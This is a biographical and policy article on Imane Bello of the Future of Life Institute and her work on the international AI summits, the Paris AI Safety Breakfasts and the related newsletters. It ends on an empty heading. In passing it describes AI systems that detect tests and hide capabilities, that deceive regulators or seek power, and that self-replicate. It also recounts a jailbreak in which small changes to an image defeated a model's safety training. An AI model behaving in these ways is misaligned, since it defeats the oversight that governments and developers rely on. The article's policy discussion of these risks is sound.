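# Imane (Ima) Bello: Career and Work in International AI Policy

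## From legal training to the Future of Life Institute

Imane (Ima) Bello is an AI policy specialist with legal training. She works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence. She is known mainly for leading FLI's work on the AI summits, a series of international government meetings that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Her name appears on FLI's recommendations to governments at those meetings. She has also hosted public breakfast talks on AI safety in Paris and written papers with University of Oxford researchers. Before joining FLI, she advised companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) on AI compliance. She has been FLI's Multilateral Engagement Lead since at least April 2025.

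### Education and the bar certificate

Most public information about Bello's life before FLI comes from one short paragraph. It appears in her staff biography, Future of Life Institute's *Imane Bello (Ima)*, and in SCAI's *Ima BELLO* (2025), a contributor page of the Singapore Conference on AI dated 26 April 2025. Apart from the job title, the wording is nearly the same, so the Singapore page does not independently confirm the biography.

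Both list a "Paris Bar Exam Certificate" and a master's in Global Governance Studies from Sciences Po Paris. She also has bachelor's degrees in the social sciences, law and political science from Sciences Po Paris, Nancy II and the Free University of Berlin. The FLI biography lists the subjects and universities separately, without stating which degree came from which university, and gives no graduation years. If the two lists follow the same order, she studied social sciences at Sciences Po, law at Nancy II and political science in Berlin, which is plausible. Sciences Po, a social sciences university in Paris, has its Franco-German undergraduate campus in Nancy, where Nancy II taught law and the humanities until it merged into the University of Lorraine in 2012. Bello speaks French, English and German, and some Spanish.

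"Paris Bar Exam Certificate", which is not an official French term, probably refers to the *certificat d'aptitude à la profession d'avocat* (CAPA), the qualification that French bar schools award. To earn it, candidates pass an entrance examination, spend about eighteen months on classes, an individual project and an internship with a practising lawyer, and then sit a final examination. CAPA holders have the training to become an *avocat*, the kind of French lawyer who may represent clients in court.

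To become an avocat, a holder of the CAPA must also enrol at a local bar and swear an oath before the court of appeal. She cannot plead for clients, open a practice or use the title, which French law protects, until she has done both. Enrolment also brings duties, including professional secrecy, compulsory insurance and submission to the bar's disciplinary rules. Someone who has the CAPA but never enrols can still work as a *juriste*, a general word for a person with a legal job, for instance in a company or an NGO. However, French law restricts the sale of legal advice to avocats and certain other occupations, with some exceptions. An avocat who leaves the bar loses the title but keeps the certificate.

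Bello's biographies establish that she earned the certificate, but neither copy mentions an oath, an enrolment or a law firm. Opening a public event in Paris in the summer of 2024, Bello (2024), in *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*, told her guests: "I used to be a lawyer specialising in human rights and new technologies." She said this to assure them that she knew the European Union's data protection law and could be trusted with their email addresses. But she was speaking French, and "lawyer" in the English transcript could stand for *avocate*, which would mean that she had once been sworn in and enrolled, or for *juriste*, which would not. Her past tense fits leaving the bar and leaving another kind of legal work equally well. The evidence therefore supports calling her legally trained and a former legal adviser, but not a current or former member of the Paris bar.

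### Legal and policy counsel on AI

Before joining the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Bello worked as "legal and policy counsel on AI". According to FLI, she advised machine-learning companies, NGOs and others on compliance in governance, risk management, ethics and human rights. FLI gives no examples of specific cases.

AI compliance usually involves more than checking a product against the law, because the law leaves much to the organisation's own procedures. A governance adviser helps decide who in the organisation is responsible for a system, including who approves the training data and who can halt a release, and what records staff must keep so that an outsider can later reconstruct a decision. In risk management, staff list the harms a system might cause, estimate how likely and serious each one is, choose measures against them, test whether the measures work, and repeat the process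 when the system or its use changes.

A human rights review considers many of the same harms from the perspective of the people affected. For example, software that ranks job applicants raises questions about discrimination, privacy, and whether rejected applicants can find out why and object. Ethics covers the remaining choices, such as whether to sell a lawful product to a particular buyer. An NGO may need this advice because it uses AI itself or wants to judge how companies and governments use it.

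Bello was already representing FLI by May 2024, before the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, entered into force that August. During her years as counsel, the Act was at most a text under negotiation that her clients could prepare for. The main binding European law for many AI developers was the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. It requires a legal basis for using personal data and an impact assessment before high-risk processing, and it restricts significant decisions made without human involvement.

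The biographies give no dates for this period and name no employer or client. They do not specify whether she was self-employed or worked for a firm, and they list no publications, teaching or talks from before her time at FLI.

Bello may have taken part earlier in BigScience, an open research collaboration that grew out of the AI company Hugging Face and the French language-technology community. BigScience built the large language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Its list of working groups includes an "Imane Bello" as a member of two. The Legal and Ethical Scholarship group discussed the law of data governance. The Privacy group studied the protection of personal information and was responsible for handling such information in the data used to train the final model.

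*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that presented the finished model, also credits an Imane Bello among the contributors to "Applications". More than a dozen other members of the legal group appear under that technical-sounding heading, so the two entries very probably refer to the same person. The paper is better evidence of actual work than the working-group list, to which participants could add their own names.

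This may be the Imane Bello of FLI, since the name, the French setting and the legal subject all fit. But more than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, with 38 countries represented. Neither list gives an affiliation for her, and the FLI Bello's biographies do not mention the project. The match is likely enough to mention, but the evidence is too weak to count this work as part of her career.

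### The Future of Life Institute and the summits

FLI was founded in 2014. Bello's *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit* (2024) described it as an independent non-profit working on "global catastrophic risks from powerful technologies". Its early reputation rests on a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, which produced the Asilomar AI Principles, one of the first sets of principles for governing AI. It has since worked on AI policy in Washington and Brussels, and it is the designated civil society body for AI recommendations under the UN Secretary-General's roadmap for digital cooperation. It also gives research grants.

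By January 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It called itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank in a description printed beneath *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025). FLI also campaigns. It publishes open letters and lobbies for particular laws, and it claims a large part of the credit for the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. In December 2026 its home page bore the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and listed an AI Safety Index and a Pro-Human AI Declaration among its recent projects. Bello's summit documents are best read as coming from an organisation with firm views about what governments should do.

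The summits have no permanent secretariat. A different government hosts each one and chooses its name and agenda, so the emphasis has shifted considerably. Point Zero Forum's *From Bletchley to Geneva*, which announces a panel at a finance and technology conference, describes a shift from caution about frontier risk at Bletchley Park to further safety work in Seoul, then inclusion in Paris and wider access to AI in New Delhi. The next summit will be in Geneva.

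| Summit | Place | Date | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, England | November 2023 | United Kingdom |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| AI Action Summit | Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair |
| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi | February 2026 | India |
| Fifth summit | Geneva | 2027 (planned) | Switzerland |

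FLI was one of the civil society organisations selected to attend the Bletchley Park summit, and it took part. No dated source connects Bello with FLI's work at that first summit, and she first appears in connection with the second.

### Her titles at the institute

The Seoul statement of 20 May 2024, issued the day before the summit opened, lists her as "AI Safety Summit Representative" and as the contact for questions from governments and others. By 5 August, when FLI published the first of the Paris breakfasts, it was introducing her as the person in charge of the AI Safety Summits. The title "AI Safety Summit Lead" in her undated staff biography belongs to this period.

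The French government left the word "safety" out of the name of the third summit. Bello explained to her breakfast guests that France wanted to promote solutions across a much wider field, including work, international governance and AI for the public good, with safety as one part of it. Her own title followed the summit's new name. On the cover of the Future of Life Institute's *Recommandations de FLI pour le Sommet pour l’Action sur l’IA* (2025), she is "Responsable du Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA", or AI Action Summit Lead.

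Bello's titles do not follow a clear sequence. The French document is dated 6 February 2025, but she had already signed a briefing on the Paris programme as "Head of Summits" on 31 January. She is unlikely to have changed jobs within the week. The French recommendations grew out of an interim set that FLI had sent in November 2024, and several of their references still carry access dates from that month, so the title on the cover may be left over from the earlier version. FLI may also have used both titles at once, one for the Paris meeting and one for the summit series. In either case, the titles describe the same line of work and are poor evidence of successive promotions.

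Her next title suggested a broader role. On 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit, SCAI listed her as "Multilateral Engagement Lead, Future of Life Institute, France". The title does not mention summits, and in diplomacy "multilateral engagement" ordinarily means dealing with many governments together, whether at summits or elsewhere.

On 9 July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's staff page, *Our people*, listed a policy team of twenty, with Bello still as Multilateral Engagement Lead. Two colleagues had related roles, Ann Deer as UN Engagement Lead and José Jaime Villalobos as Multilateral Governance Lead. The page gives no details of how the three divide the work.

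In April 2026, a year after the Singapore listing, her biography page on FLI's website still called her AI Safety Summit Lead, a title FLI had stopped using elsewhere. As of December 2026, her last confirmed title is Multilateral Engagement Lead, based on FLI's team page of 9 July.

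## What she asked governments to do at the AI summits

The three sets of recommendations that carry Bello's name, for the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, state FLI's positions. The Paris and New Delhi documents open with letters to the host government from Anthony Aguirre, who heads FLI, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded it. Readers can't tell from these two documents which ideas are Bello's and which are theirs.

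FLI's priorities changed considerably in under two years. For the Seoul summit, it mainly wanted government testing bodies to work together. For Paris, it wanted limits on the most dangerous AI behaviour and a place for China in the talks. For New Delhi, it urged countries that buy AI from abroad to test it themselves and bargain over the terms.

### Seoul: a coordinator for the safety institutes

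In FLI's statement for Seoul, Bello's main request was that AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models and study their risks, formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator. The UK had launched the first institute in November 2023, and other governments were following. FLI hoped this cooperation would eventually lead to an international agency on AI, which the UN Secretary-General had called for.

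She also asked for "compatible binding guardrails", meaning national rules that have legal force and fit together across borders, and for "credible external evaluations" of advanced AI models. In an external evaluation, people outside the company that built a model test it for dangerous abilities, since the company has a commercial reason to find its own model safe.

Governments adopted three documents in Seoul (reproduced in Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration and a statement of intent on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement. The leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for safety science, but the UK government's *Seoul Statement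 of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) does not provide for a coordinator. The governments also did not agree on binding rules or an international agency.

Some of FLI's wording is very close to the governments'. Both wrote of "credible external evaluations", of the joint creation of evaluations and data sets, and of safety as a "key element" in responsible innovation. FLI had probably seen or heard about a draft, so the similarity may not be a sign of its influence. Bello's statement, published the day before the summit, already gave the title of the expected statement of intent. It also referred to the "International AI Safety Report", as the leaders did, although the interim edition published a few days earlier was called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

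FLI wanted external evaluations of models "developed or used" in a country, but ministers limited the idea to models developed there that could pose severe risks. In the many countries that import their AI, this leaves out nearly everything citizens use.

Sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, also made voluntary promises in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which the risk from a model becomes intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But the companies promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", which left the decision largely to them. FLI used much of its Paris document to try to make these promises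 firmer.

### Paris: science, solutions and standards

*FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2024) came out in November 2024. The final set, *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), followed four days before the summit opened. Both use the headings science, solutions and standards, which FLI took from President Emmanuel Macron's description of what AI policy needed.

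Under science, FLI wanted delegates to agree on how severe the risks are. Its main concern was loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. It proposed a session where independent experts would discuss how likely this is and what could prevent it. It also suggested a live demonstration of a dangerous capability, such as political persuasion during an election, so that ministers would all have seen the same thing. Finally, it proposed that two safety institutes, for example the Japanese and the British, test one advanced model for the same risk and present their results, so that delegates could compare the two countries' methods.

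The solutions section was mostly about China. FLI argued that shared solutions need both the United States and China, and that governments know much less about Chinese AI research than about American research. An unsafe system built in a country outside the talks could still harm everyone. FLI therefore asked the French hosts to reserve part of the ministerial session for Chinese participants to present their research and safety practices. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials had already taken part in the Seoul summit, but China was not among the signatories of the ministerial statement.

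On standards, FLI wanted the Seoul promises included in the EU's Code of Practice. The EU was then drafting the Code to spell out how companies could meet the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary too, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, which carries fines. Including the Seoul promises would therefore give them some legal weight. FLI also hoped that countries outside the EU would write the promises into their own laws.

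FLI then made longer lists of requests to particular governments. It asked France to persuade the leading companies to accept independent third-party verification of their AI systems, a clearly stronger standard than "as appropriate". It also asked France to obtain the companies' safety frameworks well before the summit and publish them. FLI suggested Singapore as a future host because of its "relative diplomatic neutrality". It asked the United States to monitor whether its companies kept their promises and to press those that did not. It recommended that countries with less AI infrastructure negotiate payment for the language data they supply, and that safety institutes publish scientific findings every quarter.

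#### The five red lines

FLI asked France to establish red lines, behaviours or uses of AI that governments agree must not be allowed. Bello's documents name five but do not define them. The same five appear, in the same order, in a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued after meeting in Beijing in March 2024. In outline, they are:

- autonomous replication or improvement: a system copies or improves itself without human approval
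- power seeking: a system acts to gain undue power or influence
- assisting weapon development: a system gives people substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction
- cyberattacks: a system carries out seriously harmful attacks on its own
- deception: a system misleads its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

FLI linked three of them, replication or improvement, power seeking and deception, to loss of control. The other two are also about what people might do with AI. In Seoul, ministers had already recognised that AI could pose severe risks through deception, autonomous replication and help with chemical or biological weapons. FLI wanted governments to forbid such risks as well as describe them. That would be difficult because someone would have to establish that a system had crossed a line, and the system might be hiding it. Without the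 independent testing that FLI also asked for, governments would depend on companies to report their own violations.

#### The final version

Most of the final text is identical to the interim one. FLI added the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 and backed by 30 countries, to its account of recent progress, and cited "models released last month" to reinforce the point about Chinese capabilities. In two new recommendations, FLI asked governments to hold the summits at regular intervals, since developers were releasing new systems faster and faster, and to consider dividing future summits into two tracks.

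The proposals for the Paris programme remained in the text, although the hosts could hardly have added a live demonstration or a joint test four days before the summit. By then the proposals were mainly a public record of what FLI had wanted since November.

#### What Paris delivered

About sixty countries and international bodies, including China, signed the final statement. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada has one short paragraph on trust and safety. The signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They set no red lines, did not commit to third-party verification and did not mention loss of control.

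The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit's statement, for very different reasons according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. FLI urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. In the Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, Tegmark called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration".

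One of FLI's proposals came close to happening. In Paris, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented a joint test, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, of how well evaluation methods work across languages. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) explains that the testers wanted to know how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. The test closely resembled FLI's suggestion, which included two of the same countries. But the institutes had the idea first. Their November 2024 meeting took place some days before FLI published its interim text, and TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that they had already finished one joint test by then, on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and planned broader ones before Paris.

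The results on the other requests were mixed. CSIS found that many of the companies had kept the promise they made in Seoul on safety frameworks, but that none presented its framework at the event, where they showed new products instead. China announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute, but it is unclear whether its delegates got the ministerial slot that FLI wanted. The next summit went to India, not Singapore. As for regular meetings, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

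Safety work did continue at a lower level. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes a "Trust in AI" track that carried on with the institutes' network, the scientific report and the company commitments. France also launched a foundation for public-interest AI, which FLI had supported. However, France was already preparing the foundation. Ten days before the summit, Bello had listed it among the results to expect from the French programme, with a budget of 2.5 billion euros over five years.

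### New Delhi: the bargaining power of AI importers

For the fourth summit, FLI again arranged its aims under the host's themes, India's three Sutras of people, planet and progress. Bello's *The Future of Life Institute Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026) was published on 15 February, the day before the summit opened. Of the three papers, it gives the most detail on what AI could do.

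FLI reported that AI agents could reliably finish programming tasks that take a person about 55 minutes, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models released since then have gone far beyond that. FLI also warned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests before release may miss a dangerous ability. Its main example of harm was a large cyberattack that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used AI for 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

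FLI asked India to give senior officials a closed-door briefing on such attacks, similar to the live demonstration it had proposed for Paris but more discreet. It also wanted the new IndiaAI Safety Institute to explain its "hub-and-spoke" structure alongside institutes from other countries, as a possible model for governments still building their own capacity. FLI now asked for summits more than once a year, because AI was developing too fast for an annual meeting.

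Two of FLI's requests concerned projects it already expected the summit to advance. One was a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded research centre run jointly by several states, like the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. FLI wanted researchers to be able to evaluate safety before they received computing power and access to models. It also asked for physical and cyber protections, which auditors could check, to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading beyond the centre. It wanted poorer countries to share ownership of the centre. The other project was a safety evaluation network in the Global South, which FLI hoped would reduce dependence on assessments by foreign institutions.

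FLI argued mainly on grounds of sovereignty, saying that a government that cannot examine the AI running in its hospitals or power grid has to trust a foreign company's account of it. FLI therefore wanted every country to build the capacity to "audit, evaluate, and govern" AI systems used within its borders, wherever they come from. It had failed to win this point in Seoul in 2024, where ministers limited their commitment on external evaluation to models developed in their own countries.

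Countries that import AI have little control over how companies build it, but their consumers give them bargaining power. FLI pointed to India's 900 million consumers and proposed that emerging economies act together to demand safety documents and testing before release. It also recommended that they forbid legal personhood for AI, so that companies could not shift responsibility for harm onto their products. FLI called on India to raise safety governance with the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, and to study how automation might affect jobs such as call-centre work.

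The New Delhi document no longer includes the five red lines or the separate sections addressed to China, the United States and the EU. It still covers loss of control, but as one of several extreme risks. FLI gave no reason for dropping the red lines. A plausible reason is that the document is addressed to the host government, which is more concerned with access to AI than with banning particular behaviours.

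#### What New Delhi delivered

The fullest insider account of the summit's safety results comes from Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired its working group on safe and trusted AI. *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast from the think tank Carnegie India, covers the group's two main products. The first, the Trusted AI Commons, is a shared collection of tests, benchmarks and good practice, especially for countries with few resources. It did not receive enough money to develop new tools. The second is a guidance note on AI governance, endorsed by 22 countries, which lists issues that a national policy should address. Ravindran said almost none of those countries would have supported a prescriptive text.

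Leading AI companies also agreed to consider the Global South and to publish figures on how people use their systems. Ravindran called these commitments "lightweight", and two companies declined to sign. The commitments fall well short of the pre-release testing and safety guarantees that FLI had wanted.

A Global South research network for trustworthy AI started at the summit as an unofficial initiative. It resembles the evaluation network that FLI supported and may be the same project. Even if it is, FLI had described that network as an expected result, so its launch is not evidence of FLI's influence. Among the official results, Ravindran mentioned a proposed network of institutes for AI in science, but no CERN for AI. The next summit is in 2027, so the meetings have not become more frequent either.

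### The dispute over the summits' focus

French officials wanted a broader agenda partly because they doubted the most extreme risks. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the Paris summit, said beforehand that there was no evidence yet of AI escaping human control. In Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, she said "safety" was dropped from the summit's name because the word tends to focus attention on risks.

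There was also an economic argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed to an influential report by France's AI commission, led by the same person who organised the summit. The commission largely dismissed the severe risks as hype and suggested that talk of them helped to justify barriers to entry. Safety rules that only the richest companies can afford to follow may protect the companies that are already ahead, most of which are American. France, with a young AI industry, had an obvious interest in preventing that.

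Ravindran argued that AI offers a chance to improve basic services in poorer countries, where hundreds of millions of people lack good health care or schooling. He said that opening the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk" is the wrong approach. He rejected the charge that India had sidelined safety and estimated that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events dealt with it. But he included discussions of access, cross-border collaboration and related matters in that figure. It shows that trust in a broad sense was a major theme in New Delhi, but not how much time participants spent on the severe risks that worry FLI.

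FLI's best argument for a narrower focus holds even if development, jobs and access to technology matter, because governments already discuss them in many other places. In its Paris recommendations, FLI said the summits' "niche" was as the forum where all major governments, including China, could discuss international AI safety. A broader agenda takes time from that discussion, and a larger guest list makes agreement harder. CSIS noted that Bletchley Park had been capped at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, and that this made consensus much harder.

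The worry about entrenched companies is harder for FLI to answer. FLI funds research on the concentration of power in the AI industry and wants outsiders to check the leading companies. But testing and verification cost money, and the expense would burden a small developer more than Google. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would ease the problem, but not for a new company trying to build one.

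Events have lent some support to FLI's position, at least on cyberattacks. By the time of the podcast in June 2026, AI models could find software vulnerabilities on their own and exploit them in several steps. Ravindran called this alarming if countries were complacent, though he expected defenders to adapt by using the same tools. He was also concerned that the most capable models were concentrated in two countries, and suggested that India use access to its large market as leverage. FLI had recommended much the same in February, but Ravindran did not mention FLI and said that countries had used such leverage in other sectors.

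## Breakfasts, briefings and conferences

Bello attended the Seoul summit for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and judged it more favourably than her colleagues did. A week later, she wrote on X, "I think it was a success." FLI reproduced her post in its monthly newsletter, *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, along with a remark by its policy director, Mark Brakel, that "goodwill alone is not sufficient" to make companies behave safely. That summer Bello began explaining the next summit to the public, and over the following months she hosted talks in Paris, started a newsletter in English and French, and wrote a short guide to the summit programme.

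### The Paris AI Safety Breakfasts

The breakfasts were conversations with AI experts, held in the months before the Paris summit. In *AI Safety Breakfasts*, Bello invited "experts and enthusiasts" to discuss AI safety and asked them to register in advance. The first began at 9 a.m. on a Thursday. She introduced it in French for about five minutes, asked her guest prepared questions in English, and then called on the audience.

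FLI put the interview online with captions and transcripts in both languages. Bello had promised the audience that their questions would stay private, and the transcript includes the answers but replaces each question with a placeholder. Some mistakes in the French version look like machine translation. The English transcript garbles the name of the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati as "Raul can ban Patti", and the French one has "Raul peut interdire Patti".

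In the original French, Bello said "J'étais avocate avant", using *avocate* rather than *juriste*, so by her own account she was once a member of a bar. She did not say which one or when.

Her first guest was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. The event took place on 25 July 2024, judging by his remarks about a French football victory the night before and a global computer failure the previous week. In September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*, Bello interviewed Charlotte Stix, head of AI governance at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

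The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the third breakfast as an online event on 7 October with Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. The fourth was held in Paris in November with Rumman Chowdhury, according to FLI's *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*. Chowdhury works on algorithmic ethics, which largely concerns harms that automated systems already cause, such as discrimination. The other three guests are better known for their work on the dangers of more capable AI. FLI has since paused the series.

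Neither the invitation nor the first transcript gives an attendance figure. The first audience included specialists, since Russell mentioned someone there whose history in AI was perhaps longer than his own. FLI advertised the breakfasts in its monthly newsletter, which had more than 43,000 subscribers, but that is a poor guide to how many people came or watched.

### The conversation with Stuart Russell

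Bello asked Russell which recent advances mattered most and what to expect from AI agents that can plan over long periods. She then asked how AI might help cyberattackers, what the world would look like if it did, and what the Paris summit should achieve.

She gave few opinions of her own. She said that AI was making cyberattacks cheaper and easier for people without much expertise, but that there was no strong evidence yet that it could fully automate complex attacks in a way that favoured attackers. The interim scientific report that governments had welcomed in Seoul contained a similar assessment. The largely automated attack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 has since made that assessment out of date.

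In one summary, she wrongly said that the United States, China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed a joint commitment at Bletchley Park on testing models before release. All five signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of AI. The agreement on testing was a separate document, and China was not part of it.

#### AI progress

Russell's main point was that nobody understands how large AI models work, including the people who build them. In an early exchange he cited, ChatGPT correctly answered that an elephant is bigger than a cat. When asked which is *not* bigger, it replied that neither was bigger than the other. Russell concluded that it had no internal picture of large elephants and small cats, and so could not have used one for the correct answer either. This conclusion goes too far, because a system could have some knowledge of size and still mishandle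 the word "not".

His second, stronger example is Go programs, which had ratings of about 5,200, compared with 3,800 for the best human players. Amateurs could still beat them regularly by exploiting their failure to recognise certain groups of stones.

He also argued that people pay too much attention to computing power, when growth in training data drives progress. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of data multiplied by the size of the network. Since developers enlarge the network in proportion to the data, ten times as much data requires about a hundred times as much computation.

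Russell expected this approach to reach a plateau, partly because good text was running out. He also thought that neural networks represent some simple ideas very badly. Two lines of code can define a connected group of Go stones on a board of any size, but a network needs an enormous circuit, and a different one for each board size. He compared this to printed cosine tables, which list many values but not the rule behind them. He thought research should turn to systems built on principles that people understand, such as probabilistic programming, in which a program states how uncertain facts depend on each other.

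Russell's prediction that AI progress would plateau was wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?* reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic was warning that self-improving AI systems could soon outpace human oversight. But Russell's complaint that developers do not understand their own systems does not depend on that prediction.

#### Control and red lines

Company executives had told Russell that models in their laboratories could already make plans with hundreds of steps and adjust them when something went wrong. He considered this ability most dangerous in a system that also had access to the internet, bank accounts and email. He compared companies trying to build such systems to someone piling up enriched uranium without knowing how to prevent an explosion, and said they should stop until they could explain how they would keep control.

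Russell looked to medicine as a model for regulation, since a company must show that a drug is safe before selling it. He admitted that "safe" is very hard to define for general-purpose AI, so he suggested starting with a few things that no system should do: copy itself, break into other computers, or advise terrorists on biological weapons. These correspond to three of the five red lines that FLI put to the French government that November. The same five had appeared in the Beijing statement, and Russell was among the scientists behind it.

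#### The limits of testing

Russell's view on testing conflicted with FLI's requests for external evaluations and joint tests. He told an audience member that testing was "just the wrong way of thinking about this altogether".

A system that can plan may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers could make the conditions more realistic, for instance by giving it real internet access, but that might cause the harm they are trying to prevent. Safety training is also easy to defeat. Russell's team had made 20 or 30 invisible changes to a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, and a model that could read images then answered questions it had been trained to refuse. He wanted mathematical guarantees instead, like the calculations engineers make before people use a tall building.

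But a proof of safety needs an exact definition of safe behaviour, which Russell had just said was too hard to write for general-purpose AI. Proofs of narrower properties may be possible, but governments have to decide what to do about models that already exist. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, even though it can never show that one is safe. This is a good reason to keep FLI's proposal and not to treat a passed test as a guarantee.

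#### The summits

Russell called the Bletchley Park summit a huge success, because governments had listened seriously and 28 countries had agreed on a strong statement. Since then, he said, companies had lobbied hard to weaken the EU AI Act and to shift the focus of the French summit from safety to public investment in AI. He thought France would be repeating the mistake the United States made with Boeing. The American authorities had relaxed their checks on new aircraft, and two crashes of the 737 Max then killed 346 people. He pointed out that France is particularly strong in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software works correctly.

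He wanted the summit to discuss regulation and had little faith in voluntary standards. Internet standards work without enforcement because a message in the wrong format never arrives, but a company that ignores a safety-testing standard saves money and can still release its product. This argument applies to the promises companies made in Seoul and helps explain why FLI wanted them written into law.

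In her introduction, Bello had more diplomatically called the French plans "extremely ambitious", and she did not comment on his criticism. When he later praised the idea of asking ordinary citizens to deliberate about AI, she replied that she had created the breakfasts for discussion too. The breakfasts did open expert debate to outsiders, but people who sign up for a safety talk on a weekday morning are not very representative of the public.

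### The Sorbonne symposium

Russell returned to Paris on 14 October 2024 to speak at a Sorbonne University event, where Bengio also gave a keynote. Sorbonne Université's *Paris AI Safety Symposium* (2024) advertised a free afternoon in English on the risks of AI and on research and governance that might reduce them. Bengio spoke about applying the precautionary principle to AI, and Russell spoke about what would happen if AI research succeeded. The third keynote speaker, Dan Nechita, who led technical negotiations on the EU AI Act, spoke about geopolitics.

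Bello and Vincent Corruble, an AI researcher at the university, moderated the panel that followed. Russell and Nechita took part, along with Benjamin Prudhomme of Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The other panellists were Agnès Delaborde, who works on AI evaluation at the French national testing laboratory LNE, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing company PRISM Eval, and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face. The university had also promised speakers from Google DeepMind and the UK's safety institute, but neither organisation appears in the final line-up. An introductory tutorial that morning sold out. The organisers later put recordings of the keynotes and panel online.

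### The newsletters and the summit guide

Bello started the free AI Action Summit Newsletter on Substack, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported the second edition at the beginning of October 2024. The newsletter's description, preserved in Reletter's directory entry *AI Action Summit Newsletter*, advertised "everything you need to know" about the summit twice a month, in English and French, but it came out about once a month. The fourth edition was out by the start of December and the fifth by the end of that month, according to FLI's *2024 in Review* (2024). Reletter lists seven issues and gives no subscriber figure.

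She also writes *AI Global Governance Insights*, a free newsletter in both languages about AI policy and cooperation between governments. Reletter lists her as the author and counts ten issues. It may be a separate project, or it may be the first newsletter under a new name, since the old title made little sense after the Paris summit. Her employer, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), lists it among its own publications, so it may not be independent of FLI. In mid-2026 FLI featured it prominently on a redesigned web page about global governance.

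Bello's guide to the Paris summit, published on 31 January 2025, covers what earlier summits had achieved and lists the week's events. Scientists would brief diplomats at Saclay, south of Paris, on 6 and 7 February, followed by a weekend of cultural events. Leaders would hold round tables on 10 February and meet at the Grand Palais the next day, while businesses gathered at Station F, a Paris centre for start-ups.

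Bello argued FLI's case more openly in the opening. She wrote that OpenAI's o3 model showed a "worrying acceleration in capabilities" and that the latest models were outperforming human experts in many critical areas. She cited three benchmarks, covering abstract puzzles, competitive programming and advanced science questions. The results were good evidence of rapid progress, but the puzzles were designed to be easy for ordinary people, so a high score on them did not show that a model was better than experts. Models released since then are far more capable than o3.

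The results she expected from the summit had little to do with that warning. She listed the foundation for public-interest AI, 35 projects showing the benefits of AI in areas such as health care and climate adaptation, and an agreement on AI's environmental impact. She also listed the presentation of the International AI Safety Report, the only result that dealt directly with the risks FLI considered most serious. The guide was therefore useful to readers who wanted to know what France planned, though FLI had hoped for something quite different.

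### The Singapore Conference on AI

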